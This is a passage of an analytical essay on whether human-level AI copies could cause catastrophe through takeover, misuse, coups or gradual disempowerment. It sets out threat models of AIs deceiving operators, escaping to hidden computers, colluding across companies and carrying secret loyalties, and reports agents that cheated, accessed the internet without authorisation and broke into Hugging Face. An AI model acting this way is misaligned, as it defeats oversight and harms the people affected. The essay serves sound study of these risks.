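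Grace also doubts that ability alone gives much power. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob has more power because he lives in a society that has accumulated discoveries and can coordinate millions of people. An AI as smart as one person, with no society around it, should do about as well as Alice. Even within one society, she argues, smarter people don't run everything, and the biggest differences in power don't seem to come from intelligence.

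Grace directs these points at arguments about superhuman AI. They weaken Karnofsky's argument less, because he describes a society of millions of AIs that could share what they learn. She thinks AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing humanity's knowledge and at coordinating. She also grants that a group of AIs could make great progress if together they were more capable than a large number of people. But her doubts about ownership, legal rights and trust apply to a society of copies as much as to a single AI.

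Grace adds that people will have AI tools too. An AI that makes art would have been far faster than a human artist in 2015, but hardly faster than an artist using an image generator in late 2022. Employers may also prefer a person with good tools to an AI worker whose motives they can't check, especially for important decisions. That would keep AIs out of some of the positions they would need to take control, although the preference may not last if AI workers become much cheaper.

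The objection that AIs have no bodies has a fairly good answer. Many powerful people do no physical work themselves but pay or persuade others to do it. Karnofsky adds that AIs could operate robots and other equipment remotely. He expects some people to cooperate because they think the AIs will win and want to be on good terms with them. But human helpers can refuse, make mistakes or go to the police, and a plan that needs thousands of them would be hard to keep secret, however loyal the AI copies were to one another.

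### The off switch

People can turn off the servers that AIs run on. Karnofsky agrees that this would make a takeover harder, but he expects a large population of AIs to find a way to protect some of its computing power and expand from there. He describes several ways this could happen and says his concern doesn't depend on any one of them.

An attempt to shut down the AIs could fail even if they had no brilliant plan. If hospitals, banks and power companies relied on AI workers, switching them off would do immediate harm, so officials would want to be certain of the threat first. They might not have clear proof until late, because AIs that intended a takeover would mostly behave well in the meantime. Karnofsky compares these AIs to a population that doesn't attack its government until it sees a real chance of success.

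Having so many copies would make a shutdown easier in one way, because the hardware they need is easier to find. The 6 million copies in the middle estimate would use half the output of OpenAI's chips, which fill large buildings with heavy electricity connections. If 1% of the copies escaped to hidden computers, they would be harder to find but much weaker, with the equivalent of 60,000 workers. Copies that stayed in the data centres would have to keep deceiving their operators, and developers already use other AIs to look for such deception.

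Keeping the number of copies small might not solve the problem either. Karnofsky quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who describes a world with few AIs and plenty of computers as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." If anyone could rent enough hardware to run thousands of copies, a single escaped copy might become thousands. This is probably the best reason to take the low estimate seriously. But that would require that the copy had the model's weights or could steal them, and that nobody noticed it renting the hardware.

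In *AI Survival Stories*, Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne raise a different worry about off switches. A person has to notice the danger and press the button, and the button has to work. Even a small chance of failure adds up over the few thousand years they consider. If a shutdown system had a 0.1% chance of failing disastrously each year, independently of other years, the chance of at least one disaster in 1,000 years would be 63%. But this calculation assumes that AIs keep trying and that the system never improves.

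### Defenders with AIs of their own

Karnofsky's reply to people who hope for a balance of power works only if AIs from different companies join forces. Even a leading developer has less than a tenth of the world's AI computing power, so if copies of one company's AI revolted alone, they would face roughly ten times as many AI workers, as well as every government and army.

The revolt would therefore need AIs from several companies. Copies would have to find out which other AIs would join without approaching one that would report them. Any method that let AIs verify one another's intentions might also help their overseers find the conspirators or pose as one of them.

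Cappelen and colleagues consider a future in which hostile AIs fail to destroy humanity because they are locked in a stable conflict with each other. They doubt the stability would last, since any new ability could tip the balance and there would be many chances for this over thousands of years. Under the human-level assumption, copies don't become more able, so the balance should be steadier, although one group could still gain an advantage by getting more chips.

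Large numbers of copies could also work on defence. Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris that human-level AIs might do the equivalent of thousands of years of AI safety research within a few months. That amount of labour is plausible, since 60,000 copies would do 15,000 years of work in three months. How much they achieved would depend on how well the research could be divided and whether the copies were themselves trustworthy. He imagines safe AIs might then keep dangerous ones in check, much as law-abiding people, who outnumber criminals, do with them.

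Speed favors the defenders less, because fast copies could finish a cyberattack before anyone had installed a patch. Defenders would have an advantage in anything that requires factories, soldiers or the cooperation of the public. The outcome would then depend on whether the AIs could do decisive damage through computers alone, and nobody has shown that they could at any of the three estimates.

### Would people see it coming?

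Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that people would act on them in time. He argues that in civil wars and revolutions, people can start fighting very quickly once they see that others will join them.

Cappelen and colleagues ask what kind of accident would persuade people to ban more powerful AI. It would have to be large and clearly caused by AI, and developers would have to be unable to prevent a repeat with a small correction. Small accidents are likely but easy to dismiss, while an accident that killed half of humanity would probably lead to a ban but is much less likely. Harm alone is often not enough. People still drive even though air pollution kills about 7 million people a year and road accidents kill more than a million.

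The cheating by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 fits this pattern. AI clearly caused it, but the agents harmed no one, and by November OpenAI had released a more capable model. So a warning sign can lead to an investigation without slowing development.

Preventing accidents might make people less careful. *AI Survival Stories* describes an imaginary AI that could destroy a small city in 2030, but a safety system stops it. Since the city survives, nobody bans further development, and ten years later a stronger system destroys humanity. The three philosophers conclude that safety researchers should also prepare to use accidents and near misses to win support for restrictions. They don't claim that people should let preventable accidents happen, since an accident would certainly cause harm but might not lead to a ban.

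### Power stations and chip factories

AIs that defeated humanity would still need electricity, spare parts and new chips. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra calls AI that could do without people "self-sufficient". It would have robots to run its mines, factories and power stations, and could repair itself and keep growing even if every human died of a plague. Today's AI is nowhere near this. Fable 5.2 might write a power station's maintenance plan, but people would have to carry it out.

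Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, thinks a self-sufficient population of AIs is plausibly five to ten years away. If she is right, patient AIs could wait until then to attack. If they killed most people before that, they would soon be without power or replacement parts. Existing chips and salvaged machines might last them a while, but they would still need enough robots to maintain the electricity supply and eventually build more robots.

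This dependence makes early extinction less likely, but it doesn't rule out a takeover in which people survive and keep working. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) treats the relationship as a bargain. People have power over AIs as long as they supply things the AIs need, such as labour and chips, and can harm the AIs' interests. The paper argues that this arrangement is unstable once AIs are far more capable than people at every task.

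The human-level assumption removes that condition. A copy would be no better than a person at running a chip factory and, without a body, would be much worse at many of the jobs in it. People would therefore keep their bargaining power until robots could do the physical work. They could still lose it without any increase in AI intelligence, if ordinary factories gradually built enough robots for the copies to operate.

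### Small groups that conquered empires

Small groups have sometimes defeated far larger populations. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three such cases as possible parallels to AI. Hernán Cortés set out for Mexico in 1519 with 600 men, 16 horses and ten cannon, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*. Francisco Pizarro attacked the Inca empire with 168 men and 67 horses, according to another Macmillan chapter. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and by 1513 he had taken control of important trading ports around the Indian Ocean.

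Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* attributes the conquistadors' victories to their audacity, firepower and horses, and to divisions within the empires they attacked. The Inca ruler Atahualpa felt safe with about 40,000 soldiers nearby, but Pizarro's men ambushed and captured him, took a huge ransom and then executed him. They also formed alliances with local peoples on the way to the capital. Smallpox killed thousands of people in the Aztec capital in 1521, before Cortés took it. Disease gave Afonso no comparable help in Asia, so it can't be the whole explanation.

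Human-level AIs could have some of these advantages. They could exploit divisions, since countries and companies that distrust one another might each want the AIs' help. They might also surprise people, as Pizarro surprised Atahualpa. But they would start without a technological lead like the one guns and horses gave the Spanish, because their knowledge would come from human writing and the defenders would have the same weapons and similar AIs. To gain a lead, they would have to secretly develop new weapons and physically build them, and do both faster than everyone else.

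The copies would have some advantages that the conquistadors lacked. They would already work inside their opponents' companies and governments, know their languages and be able to act in thousands of places at once. Similarly, the organisers of a military coup can seize a state with a small force because they already hold positions in it and other officers follow their orders. After a coup, though, most of the state's employees usually keep doing their jobs under the new leaders. AIs would need people to accept them in the same way, or machines that could replace those people.

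We also can't learn how often small groups win from cases chosen because a small group won. Someone who compared AIs with enslaved workers could point to the many slave revolts that failed. Kokotajlo, who says he is not a historian, warns that his cases don't prove anything about AI. But they do show that counting the people on each side is a poor way to predict who wins, which weakens both one reply to the low estimate and Karnofsky's emphasis on huge numbers.

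### What would count as defeat?

The philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, asks what has to be true for a gain in power by AIs to disempower humanity, a link that writers on takeover often assume. He distinguishes power over people, which means being able to make them act differently, from the power to do things. Illegitimate power over people always disempowers them. But a researcher who cures cancer and becomes rich gains the power to do many things, and so do the patients. AIs could likewise become much richer and more capable without making people worse off.

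Bales describes three ways in which people could lose power:

- **Domination:** AIs have illegitimate power over people and use it.
- **Incapacitation:** people lose the ability to build decent lives, for example because they can't get food or shelter.
- **Disenfranchisement:** humanity no longer influences how civilisation develops.

People might lose control of civilisation to AIs but still live comfortably, for example if the AIs paid them well for their work. Bales concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require AI to gain an extreme amount of power. This is most plausible if AIs have goals that span long periods and huge areas and that more resources would always help them achieve. An AI whose only goal is to complete today's stock trades has little reason to try to influence who runs the world in a century.

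Bales's analysis also shows how the human-level assumption affects the motive for domination. Very weak AIs couldn't control people, and extremely capable ones might not need to, because they could do all the work themselves and would have little to fear. Bales calls the range between the two a "Goldilocks zone", in which AIs can overpower people but still want their labour or worry about their resistance. Human-level AIs without enough robots would need people's labour and have reason to fear them. Karnofsky's other premises have to establish that these AIs could also overpower people.

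Even there, AIs might do better by trading than by fighting. War is costly, they couldn't be sure of winning, and people would retaliate with whatever AIs they still controlled. Bales compares this with countries that buy what they want from each other when they could try to seize it. Trade would appeal more to AIs with only a slight advantage over people than to a superintelligence that was certain to win. Trade could still leave people dependent on AIs, but that isn't the outcome Karnofsky describes.

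Karnofsky doesn't think a successful takeover would necessarily kill everyone. He told Wiblin and Harris that AIs expanding through space might give up very little by leaving people a good life on Earth. They would still have taken control of everything else, and people would have no way to get it back.

### Would a plateau protect us?

Cappelen and colleagues describe four ways humanity might survive: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, people ban dangerous AI, powerful AIs do not have the goal of destroying humanity, or people reliably detect and disable those that do. They argue that the first, a technical plateau, might not be enough if it came at human level, because millions of human-level AIs could end up controlling large parts of the economy and of weapons systems. They call this "supernumerosity", as opposed to superintelligence.

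So a plateau in AI capability protects us only if it comes early enough or if people limit what AIs control. The argument that AIs would be dangerous even if they plateaued at human level is short, and it assumes that people would put them in charge of weapons and that a conflict would follow. *AI Survival Stories* therefore gives a reason not to rely on a plateau, but it doesn't estimate how likely human-level AIs would be to win.

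The same distinction affects the philosophers' rough estimates of the risk. They multiply the chances that each of the four protections fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each has a 50% chance of working, the chance of disaster is 6.25%. Someone might give the technical plateau a 50% chance because they think superintelligence might be impossible. If they then accepted that only a plateau below human level would help, and gave that a 10% chance, their estimate would rise to 11.25%. If every protection had a 10% chance of working, the estimate would be about 66%. The numbers are illustrations, and they vary widely because of disagreements that the method can't settle.

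Disaster in these calculations includes extinction, a drastic fall in population and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It does not include AIs taking political control while leaving people free in their private lives. The risk is higher if that also counts as defeat, as it might for Bales under the name of disenfranchisement.

### Would AIs try?

Karnofsky's essay sets aside the question of why AIs would want to defeat people, so the most important premise is still unproven. Dung argues in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* that taking power from humanity would help AIs achieve a large range of misaligned goals. An AI that wanted money, scientific knowledge or more copies of itself could get more of each if people couldn't interfere. Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, call this the problem of power-seeking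 and review the reasons AIs might seek and gain power.

Grace answers that a takeover being useful for an AI's goal isn't enough reason to attempt one, because trying also has drawbacks. For example, she wants a good romance, and owning the universe might help a little, but trying to conquer it would be an absurd way to find one. An attempt would be riskier for human-level AIs than for superhuman ones, since human-level AIs could easily lose. Suppose that cooperating with people gives an AI 60% of what it wants, a successful takeover gives it everything, and a failed one gives it nothing. It should attempt a takeover only if its chance of winning is above 60%. Human-level AIs would therefore have less reason to try, as well as a lower chance of succeeding.

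AIs might also not pursue any goal so consistently. Grace points out that a system can do a job reliably without looking for every possible way to do it better, just as employees can try to make a company profitable without breaking the law. Most commercial tasks last days or years, and she doubts that developers have much reason to train AIs to care about the distant future. She also compares AIs with corporations, which have goals, seek power and can do things that no individual could, yet people generally keep them under some control. But corporations are made of people who can refuse orders or report crimes, and a company staffed entirely by copies of one model might lose that safeguard.

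Fear could give AIs a reason to fight even if they didn't want to rule anyone. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a game in which people choose whether to trust an AI or act against it first, and the AI chooses whether to cooperate or fight. Mutual trust can last if the AI gains less from fighting than from cooperating. Otherwise, people should expect an attack, so they act first and the AI fights. An AI that expects people to attack soon also has more reason to strike. In a race between countries, where officials are afraid and can't inspect one another's systems, human-level AIs might therefore come into conflict with people without having planned a takeover.

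In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025 after he had joined Anthropic, Karnofsky said that humanity was handling the arrival of AI about as badly as possible. He still gave roughly even odds that things would go well.

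## Testing the arguments about misuse, seizure of power and gradual loss of control

Karnofsky assumes, without arguing for it, that AIs would want to defeat people. Three other arguments that AI could lead to catastrophe don't depend on that assumption. People might use AI to carry out biological or cyber attacks, a small group might use it to seize a state, or people might slowly lose control of society because its institutions no longer need them.

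Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, sort AI risks by cause. Misuse comes from people who intend harm, and misalignment comes from AIs with the wrong goals. Systemic risks come from changes AI causes in economies and politics that no single actor intends. They also separate catastrophes, which affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow recovery, from existential risks, which don't allow recovery.

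### An expert for every attacker

The argument that people will use AI for mass attacks has four premises:

1. Some people want to cause mass harm but don't know how.
2. AI gives them the help they would otherwise need from an expert.
3. They can get the materials, and neither the AI company's safeguards nor the police stop them.
4. Doctors, officials and security staff can't contain the damage in time.

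Only the second premise depends directly on what AI can do, and an AI that gives competent advice would satisfy it. Many biologists already have dangerous skills, but hardly any of them want to kill people at random. Suppose one person in a million would release a deadly virus if they could, and 30,000 people know how. The expected number of people with both the will and the skill is 0.03. If AI gave the same skill to another 100 million people, that number would rise to about 100. These figures are invented, but they show how the danger could grow enormously even if AI added nothing to what experts already know.

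The ability to copy a model matters a great deal because a university needs years to train one virologist, while a developer can let millions of people consult the same model at once. Speed matters much more for cyberattacks than for biological attacks.

### What the uplift studies found

Researchers test the second premise by comparing people who use AI with people who have only the Internet, and they call the difference uplift. Early trials found little uplift. In 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students and measured at most a mild improvement, which was not statistically significant, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026).

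Later models helped more with planning. Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026) describes a trial in which Anthropic gave people up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for acquiring biological weapons. One group had only the Internet, and the other had Claude without its usual safeguards. The uplift over the Internet-only group was 2.53-fold for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70-fold for the smaller Sonnet 4. Anthropic then put stricter protections on Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education who tried to make such weapons. Even with a good plan, they would still need materials, practical skill and persistence to make one.

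Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of difficult computer-based biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between working with AI and without it, while 47 people with scientific backgrounds each worked under only one of these conditions. Novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also outscored experts without it on three of the four problem sets that the experts had tried. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so the novices were not using them as effectively as possible. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

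In a laboratory, the advantage almost disappeared. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without AI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received training only in safety and how to use AI. Their tasks used a harmless virus to model the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

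So few people finished the trial that it could have missed a moderate effect of AI. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 69% of its members grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the others. Because so few people had finished, the researchers added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. It suggested that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. Even the top of that range is far below the jump in the invented example. Both groups said that YouTube was the most helpful resource.

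*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, also concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for work in a laboratory.

### Is practical skill a barrier?

Doubters often explain the gap by saying that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire only through practice and not from written advice. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), who draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological harm requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard.

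In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the transcripts of the 2025 trial and found that the models had frequently given wrong advice, so lack of practice was not the only thing holding the novices back. Developers can fix wrong advice far more easily than they can give people experience, and Rodriguez et al. also found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice.

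More accurate advice might still not help a beginner much, and the one recent trial of this kind is too weak to settle the question. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using either Reflection's model, Beam, or a rival, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. But the trial compared the models only with each other, so it can't show what either adds to an Internet search, and Reflection says it had too few participants for statistical significance.

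By definition, a copy of a human-level AI would advise a beginner as well as a capable virologist could on a video call, so bad advice would no longer be a problem. We still don't know how far a beginner could get with a good adviser who can't physically help. The 2025 trial doesn't show this because its advisers made too many mistakes.

Some would-be attackers have scientific training. In 2026, Anthropic stopped several attempts by scientists to use its models for research that could contribute to biological weapons, Último Segundo reports. The Greek news site Enikos, summarising a *New York Times* analysis, reports that some requests appear to have come from state laboratories. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University, told the *Times* that models such as Claude have so far had a relatively limited effect on the risk, though this could change as developers improve models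 built specifically for biology.

### How bad could an attack be?

At human-level capability, the misuse argument is a stronger case for catastrophe than for extinction. An AI that matches a professional can help people do what professionals can already do, mostly with known diseases. The 1918 influenza killed 50 to 100 million people, and humanity recovered. Designing something far worse than any natural disease would probably take more than professional skill.

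Some specialised AI models already exceed that limit. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that in 2026 Stanford and the Arc Institute used models trained on genomes to design 16 working viruses that infect bacteria. The human-level version of the argument may therefore understate the danger from experts with such tools, even if it describes the danger from novices fairly well.

The fourth premise, that defenders can't contain the damage, is stronger for biology than for hacking. Chan and colleagues point out that cyberattack and cyberdefence are both largely digital, so AI could speed up both. A virus spreads by itself, but people must manufacture vaccines, distribute them and give them to patients one at a time.

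The second premise is stronger for hacking. Direct evidence about novices is scarce. In a small case study, *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, Schachner (2026) found that AI agents made it easier for beginners to get started in hacking contests by giving them an overview and guidance. But an attacker may not need to learn. The OpenAI agents that worked together outside their instructions in July 2026 also gained unauthorised access to the Internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to get private information. No person planned that attack, and someone who could direct agents like these would need only the intention to attack.

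### Replacing the people who could refuse

Anyone who seizes a state needs soldiers, police and officials to go along with it, and those people can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could remove this obstacle, so that a very small group, or even one person, could take power in an established democracy. Their argument has roughly these premises:

1. AIs do much of the work of soldiers and officials, or could quickly take it over.
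2. A small group controls those AIs, and they obey it even when it breaks the law.
3. The people who still have jobs in the state can't stop the coup by refusing to cooperate.
4. Nobody else has the means to defeat the group.

Davidson and his co-authors consider AI that is more broadly capable than people and describe three ways it could help someone seize power. Leaders could replace their staff with AIs that are loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could build secret loyalties into its systems, so that military robots pass every security test and later carry out a coup. Or a few insiders could have exclusive access to superhuman abilities in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking.

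Only the last of these fails under the human-level assumption. Soldiers of ordinary ability have carried out coups for centuries. Plotters need obedience more than brilliance, so a copy that does an average officer's job and never refuses an order is more useful to them than a genius who might refuse. Because the copies share weights, the plotters would have to make only one model loyal instead of recruiting people one by one.

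The number of AI copies matters because controlling a population takes many people. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time staff to watch 16 million people, or one for every 180. At that ratio, the United States would need almost 2 million. A government that tried to recruit that many would have trouble finding them and keeping the plan quiet. Two million AI copies would be a third of the middle estimate for one large developer in late 2026, and they could read every message as it arrived.

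The table gives a rough judgement of which roles copies could fill.

| People a coup depends on | How they could stop it | Could human-level copies replace them? |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers and riot police | Refuse to shoot or make arrests | Only if the copies control armed drones or robots |
| Intelligence officers | Warn parliament or the press | Largely, since most of the work is reading, listening and writing |
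| Civil servants | Ignore orders or go on strike | Largely, except for work on site |
| Technicians in data centres | Switch off the computers | For software, yes; for power and hardware, no |

Plotters don't need to replace everyone with AI. A president who has the army's support but expects the civil service to strike needs AI copies only to do the office work. Speed would help plotters in the first days, when opponents are still finding out what has happened and deciding whether to resist.

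### What a lead over rivals adds

The fourth premise depends on who else has AI. If courts, opposition parties, regional governments and other companies have copies as good as the plotters', they can use them to detect the plan and organise against it. The outcome then depends on what else each side controls. A head of government or a general starts with an army and a legal claim to people's obedience, so loyal human-level copies may be enough for them to seize power without a technological lead.

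To seize a state from outside, the head of an AI company would need copies of the company's AI installed in the state's armed forces, perhaps secretly loyal to that person, or so large a lead that the state couldn't defend itself. A moderate lead in the number of human-level copies would probably not be enough, for the same reason that one company's copies would struggle to win a revolt alone. Chan and colleagues argue that existing checks on power work only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others. They suggest that an intelligence explosion could turn a state's modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one. Seizing power from outside therefore depends much more on rapid self-improvement than seizing it from within.

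The evidence for this argument is indirect, because nobody has attempted a coup of this kind. Current models sometimes disobey instructions, cheat and misrepresent their work, as Chan and colleagues note, so a general who replaced officers with them would be taking a serious risk. But the same unreliability makes hidden loyalties harder to rule out. As people do less of the research that produces new models, they may lose the opportunity and the expertise to find such faults.

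A democracy probably wouldn't knowingly hand its army and civil service to AIs that obey one person, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how it might happen anyway. Because states compete, a country that relies on human soldiers and administrators may fear falling behind one that doesn't. Leaders may also prefer AI officials because they don't take bribes, build rival power bases or object on grounds of conscience. Each replacement could have a respectable reason, and people might not ask whom the AIs would obey in a constitutional crisis until one occurred.

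Davidson and his co-authors propose several precautions. Developers could train AIs to refuse to help with a coup, let outsiders audit them for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several groups. Governments could buy AI for critical work from more than one independent supplier. If AIs reliably refused illegal orders, replacing officers with them could even make coups harder. But a government worried about takeover by misaligned AIs will want its AIs to obey the people in charge, and obedient AIs would also be useful to someone plotting a coup.

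### Losing influence without an enemy

Kulveit and colleagues describe a third kind of catastrophe, in which AI doesn't rebel and nobody carries out a coup. Their argument has six claims, which reduce to these:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't function without human work and thought.
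2. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
3. Where these systems already reward things that harm people, AI pursues the rewards more effectively.
4. Losses spread from one system to another, for example when companies use their wealth to change laws.
5. Eventually people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and may not even be able to meet their basic needs.

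Buying coffee illustrates the first claim. Farmers, drivers and baristas provide coffee because customers can pay for it, and customers earn most of their money by working. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have been around 60% of national output for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. If AI did most of the work, most of the money now paid for labour would go elsewhere, and businesses would have less reason to make what people want.

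States also depend on human taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, which gives citizens leverage even where they have no vote. Kulveit and colleagues compare a highly automated state with countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments can be less responsive to their citizens because they depend less on taxing them. In culture, even a harmful ideology has so far needed living followers to spread it, which has limited how destructive it could become. AIs that wrote and passed on ideas would weaken that limit.

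None of this requires an AI that is smarter than people. An employer choosing between a person and an AI cares about quality and price, so an AI that does the job about as well for less is enough. On some tasks even a slightly worse one would do. GPT-5 was already far cheaper than a software engineer for short debugging jobs. A company can also expand its AI workforce as fast as it can pay for chips. Minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes raise the cost of employing people and mostly don't apply to AI. Young people who expect AI to take a job may not train for it, which gives employers another reason to use AI. Extra speed makes human oversight harder, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

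An AI can also contribute to a gradual loss of control while doing exactly what its user asks. A bank might automate its lending, a newspaper its articles and a ministry its correspondence, and each decision may be sensible on its own. No one chooses the combined result, so aligning each AI with its user's wishes wouldn't prevent it.

How bad the outcome is depends on whether robots can do physical work cheaply. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people live well but no longer steer the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which AI businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. People would keep some income and bargaining power from jobs such as nursing patients, repairing roofs and harvesting crops until robots became cheap enough to replace them. Human-level AI without cheap robots therefore makes relative disempowerment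 much more plausible than absolute disempowerment.

### Would people let it happen?

People would probably notice if they were losing their jobs and influence, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that noticing may not be enough to stop it, because the pressures reinforce one another. Voters could ask the state to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But citizens would then depend on the state for their income, while the state would no longer depend on their taxes. A company or country that refused to automate might lose out to one that automated. The growing wealth of AI companies would also help them persuade politicians and the public not to interfere.

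Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the loss of human control but hardly any that would slow it down, and that their society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. People often act on what they expect before it happens. If customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. Fear of AI could likewise produce strikes, new political movements and bans long before AI had taken over most work.

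Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to go through it. Different countries might decide differently, or reverse course later. Jedlička doesn't find this entirely reassuring, since the conflict over AI could itself be a major upheaval. A "social singularity" is a break in society caused by people's expectation of advanced AI, whether or not the AI arrives.

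The objection is a good reason not to treat gradual disempowerment as a forecast, but it is weaker against the claim that people lose leverage as institutions need them less. Workers can win a strike when their employer can't replace them, and soldiers can protect a protest by refusing to fire. Both kinds of resistance would still be possible early on but might not be later. Resistance is therefore most likely to work before the harm is obvious, when it is hardest to organise.

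Wages could mislead people about how much time they have. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. Several years of rising pay would therefore not show whether their argument is right. They propose more direct measures, such as AI's share of national output, the share of major corporate decisions made by AIs and the amount of money AIs spend without supervision.

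### If AI spreads slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give reasons to expect a slow transition. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the Internet, which transformed society over decades. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and the adoption of those products. New methods can arrive suddenly, but companies and public bodies still need to change their procedures, train staff and learn which mistakes the products make.

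That can take decades. The benefits of electricity hardly appeared in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they redesigned whole factories around production lines. Hospitals had a similar problem with an AI tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests, but in use it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly relied on doctors having spotted the illness.

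By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it was used in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. These figures are old, and some employers have adopted it much faster since, though the clearest cases are AI companies such as Anthropic, which are not typical employers.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, AI would still affect the world only as fast as it was adopted. They expect people and organisations to remain in control, and more and more jobs to consist of directing and checking AI.

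Kapoor and Narayanan restated their view in November 2026 with Rishi Bommasani, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan 2026). They call advanced AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the prospect of recursive self-improvement seriously, but still argue that human and organisational change, more than capability, will set the pace of its effects. They disagree with people who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle, and with those who want to protect existing institutions from any disruption. If clinical trials delay new medicines, for instance, they want to find ways to speed up the trials while keeping patients safe. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence against AI risks.

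Slow adoption offers little protection against misuse. An attacker can use a new model on the day it comes out, while a hospital or power company may need years to approve the same model for defence. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they look for defences beyond aligning the models and limiting who has them. Some of this work has begun. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times. The United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a *Science* article listed by Homeland Security Newswire. The research organisation RAND recommends several layers of protection, including limits on access, screening of ingredients and detection of misuse, because no single safeguard can stop every attacker.

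Slow adoption helps more against a coup. If an army takes 20 years to trust AI with weapons, lawmakers have 20 years to decide whose orders the AI must follow and how to check it for hidden loyalties. A determined leader could shorten that period, since reasons for caution such as regulation and fear of accidents matter less to someone who plans to break the law. Wide access to AI makes misuse easier, but it may make a coup from outside the state less likely, because one group then has more trouble gaining a decisive lead.

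Gradual disempowerment could happen at any speed, so slow adoption would delay it but not prevent it. The main disagreement is over whether people who oversee AI would keep control. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI labour to become too fast, extensive and complex for close oversight, and think that companies which insisted on it would lose to those that didn't. Narayanan and Kapoor point to medicine and driving, where regulation and the consequences of mistakes have already forced companies to go slowly. Their examples show that people can restrain AI where a failure kills someone or leads to a lawsuit. A ministry that gradually stops needing its citizens may never have such a failure. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

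## What human-level AI would add to AI research

The arguments about takeover, misuse, coups and gradual disempowerment can all hold even if AI copies stay at human level. The assumption that they stay there is hardest to maintain when the copies do AI research. A developer running millions of copies, each as able as a capable professional, could assign them to its next model, and their work might increase the number of copies, the ability of each copy, or both.

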